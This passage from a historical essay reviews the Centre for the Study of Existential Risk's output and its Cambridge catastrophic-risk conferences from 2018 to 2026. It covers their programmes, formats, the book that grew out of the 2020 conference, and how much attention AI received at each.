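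Brimblecombe-Fox had already been interested in catastrophic risk since reading Rees's book in 2010, and Ó hÉigeartaigh later named her among the artists and scholars of culture who had approached CSER themselves. People who accept an invitation to such an event are also likely to enjoy it, so her account is better evidence of what happened in the workshop than of what the other guests thought.

### Questions about CSER's output

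At the end of 2018, a reviewer assessing AI safety organisations for donors examined CSER's publications. He put the centre's annual budget at around $1 million and found it plausible that many of the *Futures* papers would not have existed without CSER. He was less persuaded by Currie's argument that existential risk research needs unusual creativity, since a danger like solar flares might call for diligence instead.

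Ó hÉigeartaigh thanked the reviewer and listed fourteen more publications from the same period. A reader then asked which work he was proudest of, and what kind of research would count as success if CSER kept producing it. He chose Avin and colleagues' classification of catastrophes, the report on the malicious use of AI, and an exercise in which experts identified emerging issues in bioengineering. Participants at a 2017 meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention had told CSER that such exercises were useful to them.

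He also chose the paper by Jones, O'Brien and Ryan. He said that while they were finishing it, CSER had helped Jones and a team of students set up the parliamentary group. A CSER researcher had mentored Jones at Cambridge, so CSER's influence on the group is more likely to have come from everyday supervision than from a talk at the 2016 conference.

Ó hÉigeartaigh stressed that these were his own choices. He sensibly looked for new ways of analysing risks, better methods of foresight, and work that institutions can use or that CSER can help to put into practice. He did not credit either conference with any of the successes, although two of the papers he picked had featured at the first one.

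He also promised papers on the evidence behind claims about existential risk, the subject of Beard's talk. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* (2020) summarises one that reviewed the methods used to quantify such risks. The paper found that the existential risk community still frequently relied on poor applications of these methods when better ones existed. Another CSER publication from those months criticised the field for making too little progress towards a shared framework, and suggested that a committed funder could transform it.

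Luke Kemp joined CSER in the months after the conference and contributed to the conference report. He later published a broader critique with Carla Zoe Cremer, who had taken part in CSER's research meetings as a visiting student. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that existing approaches to existential risk were "not yet fit for purpose" and might even increase harm. Some of the problems they raised, such as uncertainty and the tools for assessing risk, had been on the conference programme at Jesus College. They also warned about the dangers of exceptional measures to prevent a catastrophe, which was not one of the conference's four themes.

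## The 2020 conference online, and how the series continued

CSER planned to hold its third conference on 6 and 7 April 2020. It had written its winter progress report in February, and updated it as the COVID-19 pandemic spread to mark what could no longer go ahead. CSER (2020) listed the conference as postponed, along with two public lectures and some academic visits. The conference took place online from 16 to 19 November.

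CSER kept the conference invitation-only, even though an online event has no limit on seats. It explained in a later progress report that this was "to allow for in-depth collaboration", and on the event page that it was limiting numbers so that participants could discuss the subject and meet one another. The conference had a keynote by Rees and seven sessions, spread over four days instead of the two in the April plan. CSER later listed the talks for six of the sessions, each with only two speakers, which probably left time for questions. It also put the talks and discussions on its website, where people who hadn't been invited could watch them.

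The limit was reasonable because a thousand people cannot hold a conversation the way a few dozen can. But it also removed much of the benefit of meeting online, which could have allowed people to take part who could not afford to travel to Cambridge.

It is hard to tell whether the small format worked. Beforehand, CSER wrote that it intended the conference to help develop the community. Three weeks afterwards, CSER wrote in *Cartoons from our 2020 conference* (2020) that it hoped the conference had done so. It did not say how many people took part or what they thought. The surveys that Barnes recommended would have been especially easy to run at an online meeting.

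### A programme built on a 2003 book

The conference was called "2020 Hindsight: Our Final Century Revisited", after Rees's 2003 book. Rees recalled in the New Statesman (2014) that he had titled the book *Our Final Century?*, but the British publisher deleted the question mark and the American publisher changed "Century" to "Hour". The question mark suited the book, because Rees did not expect humanity to wipe itself out. He did think people would be lucky to avoid devastating setbacks this century, the first of Earth's 45 million in which one species could determine the fate of the biosphere.

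One session was named after the book's most quoted number. According to CSER's *50/50*, Rees gave humanity an even chance of reaching 2100 without a truly global catastrophe. If the risk were the same every year from 2003, it would be about 0.7% a year. The chance of reaching 2020 without a catastrophe would have been 89%, so 17 years without one could hardly confirm or refute the estimate.

Whether Rees's catastrophe had already arrived by November 2020 depends on whether COVID-19 counts as a global catastrophe or only the collapse of civilisation does. The organisers raised this problem of definition in the abstract. They also asked whether researchers should publish their estimates at all, given that these disagreed. The methods they mentioned ranged from the geological record to the "doomsday argument", which infers how long humanity is likely to last from the number of people who have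 already lived.

Another session started with Rees's distinction between "error" and "terror", meaning catastrophes that individuals cause by accident and those they cause on purpose. In CSER's *Global Justice and Global Catastrophic Risk*, the organisers proposed global injustice as a third source of risk, somewhere between the two. For example, a government that protects its oil industry acts deliberately but does not intend to damage the climate. Bentley Allan, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, spoke about inequality and the energy transition, and Ndidi Nwaneri, a development consultant, spoke about extreme poverty and catastrophic risk.

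The session on natural disasters drew on Rees's point in the book that people have always lived with asteroids and supervolcanoes. CSER's *CCCR 2020* (2020) treated these hazards as "something of a baseline" for judging other risks. The speakers were Doug Erwin, who studies ancient extinctions at the Smithsonian Institution, and Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer. In his title, Johnson asked what would have happened if the dinosaurs had had a space programme.

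Erwin and Johnson later wrote a chapter with CSER's Lara Mani for *The Era of Global Risk*, a book edited by Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023) that grew partly out of the conference. They argue that natural risks are growing, even though the hazards are ancient, because human society has become larger and more complex. An eruption that would have ruined one region a thousand years ago could now interrupt trade and food supplies across the world. This complicates the idea of a baseline, because researchers can use the frequency of eruptions as a fixed standard of comparison, but not the harm eruptions do.

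Two sessions were about what researchers owed to their predecessors and to the public. In the abstract for the history session, CSER found it odd that a field devoted to long-term thinking so often overlooked earlier writers and scientists, such as Mary Shelley and Rachel Carson. The titles of the talks were more about policy than history. Francesco Calogero, a former head of Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, argued that nuclear deterrence makes a nuclear catastrophe more likely. Malcolm Potts, a public health professor, called for slowing population growth, which Kuhlemann had described as a neglected problem.

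The other session was about scientists' responsibility for the risks their research creates. Stuart Parkinson, who directs a campaigning group of about 700 scientists, engineers and others, asked whether the way science is organised makes existential risks worse. In *Science governance*, Parkinson (2020) called for changes in research priorities and better communication about catastrophic risks. Lalitha Sundaram of CSER later argued in *The Era of Global Risk* that people who study these risks had thought too much about regulating science from outside and too little about how scientists could govern themselves, for instance through education and professional bodies.

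### AI in the programme and in the book that followed

None of the seven session titles mentions AI, but in the abstract for a session on the long-term future, CSER gave AI and climate change as examples of risks that come from social and technological progress. *Governing Science*, CSER's abstract for Parkinson's session, includes computer science among the kinds of research that endanger everyone.

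This is weak evidence of what people discussed. The titles do not mention pandemics either, yet Nancy Connell of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave a talk comparing the dangers of the life sciences in 2003 and 2020. Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute spoke about how much humanity could hope for and how much was at stake, a subject that could easily include AI. Heather Roff spoke alongside Parkinson about culture, political regimes and "distributed control" in the governance of science, which could also include AI. Roff was also a fellow of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, CSER's sister centre.

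The abstract for Rees's online talk on 25 September listed biotechnology, cyber technology and AI as technologies that let small groups cause massive disruption through error or terror (University of Cambridge, 2020). If Rees repeated this argument in the keynote two months later, AI was one of three examples.

CSER was still interested in AI. Of the six researchers it welcomed in the months before the conference, three worked mainly on AI, and the centre also supported a European Commission plan to have independent centres test high-risk AI systems. The conference's theme is a more likely explanation for the gap in the programme, because the organisers drew their sessions from a book that had treated runaway AI as a fringe idea. AI safety researchers also still had their own meetings, including a workshop in New York that Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to organise in February 2020.

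*The Era of Global Risk* gave AI more space, with two of its ten chapters. One is the history of AI safety by Burden and colleagues. In the other, Matthijs Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke examined military AI. They thought autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future, mainly because of their cost and the number that could be built. They were more worried about AI in and around nuclear weapons. For example, a state might automate part of the decision to launch, or AI might leave leaders with less time to think. A general conference should be good at finding this kind of link between hazards, though neither chapter corresponds to a session in 2020.

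Most of the book has a much clearer link to the conference. Beard and colleagues wrote in their acknowledgements that many chapters grew out of its panel discussions. Besides Erwin and Johnson, two other outside speakers became authors. Connell contributed to the chapter on biotechnology, and Sheri Wells-Jensen, a linguist who had shared Sandberg's session, wrote a chapter with Beard on including disabled people in work on existential risk. They argued that disabled people are experts in vulnerability and adaptation, so a field that treats them only as potential victims wastes knowledge it needs.

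These partnerships are stronger evidence of new connections than anything in the *Futures* issue, because they joined CSER staff with a NASA official, a palaeobiologist and a linguist. The authors would still have to confirm that the conference brought them together. In *Afterword*, the book's closing essay, Beard described the conference as an attempt to survey work in the field and find a place in it for CSER's own research. CSER may therefore have chosen some of the speakers because it already wanted to work with them.

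### The conferences of 2022, 2024 and 2026

According to CSER's (2022) programme, the next conference in the series ran from 19 to 21 April 2022 at Jesus College, with a day each on future risks, real catastrophes and global solutions. A panel compared COVID-19, which had disrupted the previous conference, with AIDS and the Fukushima nuclear accident.

Some participants attended the 2022 conference in person and others joined online. CSER's *CCCR 2022* (2022), an account of the first day, describes an icebreaker that Pablo Suarez of the Red Cross ran to introduce everyone. That afternoon, seven-minute "lightning talks" ran online at the same time as a workshop on forecasting biological risks. This gave remote participants a session designed for them, but separated them from anyone who chose the workshop.

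AI again had its own session, which ran for an hour and a half on the first morning. Tina Park of the Partnership on AI, a group that brings companies together with researchers and campaigners, gave a keynote on involving affected communities in AI development. Three researchers then presented different ways of studying risks from future AI. Jess Whittlestone spoke about analysing them systematically, and Avin spoke about exploring them through role-play. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, covered the technical side, including alignment, the problem of making an AI system act on the values of the people it is meant to serve.

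AI came up elsewhere in the programme. On the third day, the lawyer Shin-Shin Hua asked whether regulating AI meant "governing the ungovernable". Three of the 24 lightning talks had titles about alignment, superintelligence or deceptive AI. Lucero-Matteucci gave another of the lightning talks, on the pressures facing the people and systems that control nuclear weapons.

The 2024 conference, held in central Cambridge on 17 and 18 September, was entirely in person. CSER invited submissions from students, researchers, practitioners and policymakers, and charged a registration fee. Tickets sold out. CSER wrote in its announcement, *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2024* (2024), that it had established a close network of researchers and now wanted to "grow that community further".

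The open call produced a varied programme. According to CSER, the 25 talks in the main sessions covered flooding in the Himalayas, Latin America's part in managing catastrophic risk, and African perspectives on the subject. Jenty Kirsch-Wood, a United Nations official from outside existential risk research who had given a keynote in 2022, returned to chair a session with Mani. Sandberg, who had spoken at both previous conferences, joined a panel on the field's recent history.

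The 2024 conference had no session on AI, and only two of the 25 talks had AI in their titles, compared with eight of the 30 posters. Those eight included a classification of the systemic risks from general-purpose AI and a proposal for international agreements on AI safety. People who answered the call were evidently interested in AI, but without a list of rejected submissions it is impossible to say whether the organisers preferred other subjects for the talks.

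CSER scheduled the next conference for 17 and 18 September 2026 at Magdalene College, with a focus on governance. The University of Cambridge's booking page, *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk (CCCR), 17-18 September 2026* (2026), advertised in-depth sessions on climate breakdown, technology and AI, and threats to health. A standard ticket cost £120 and a student ticket £60, and CSER offered a limited number of bursaries for people who could not afford to attend. The call for posters, in *CSER's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk* (2026) from C2D3, a data-science centre at the university, listed "AI and emerging technologies" as one of four sessions. Both notices predate the event and describe only what CSER planned, so they are not evidence of what anyone said there about AI.

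### Reasons for the changes

The 2020 conference moved online because of the pandemic. CSER said it made the 2024 call open to enlarge a network it considered well established. That order makes sense, since newcomers gain more from joining a community that already exists. The Templeton grant that supported the 2020 conference had ended by 2024, so the fee may be connected with a loss of funding, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

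Opening the conference to applicants did not necessarily make it easier to attend. A researcher in Nairobi could apply to the 2024 conference without an invitation but would have had to travel to Cambridge, while those invited in 2020 could attend online.

AI's share of the programme did not grow steadily as the technology advanced. AI had a day in 2016, no session in 2018 or 2020, a session in 2022, none in 2024 and a planned one in 2026. The choice of theme explains much of this. For 2024, CSER noted that people sometimes saw the field as focusing on a few hazards, and it asked for work on neglected ones, such as antibiotic resistance and pollution. AI was no longer neglected by then, so such a call would favour other subjects.

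In 2023, Beard and colleagues warned that the field was starting to split, for instance between people who study environmental risks and people who study technological ones. The 2018 conference had given both groups the same problems to work on. For 2026, CSER planned separate sessions on climate, AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, with governance as the common theme. Separate sessions could let specialists go into more depth, but a climate lawyer, for example, could spend most of the two days with other climate lawyers.
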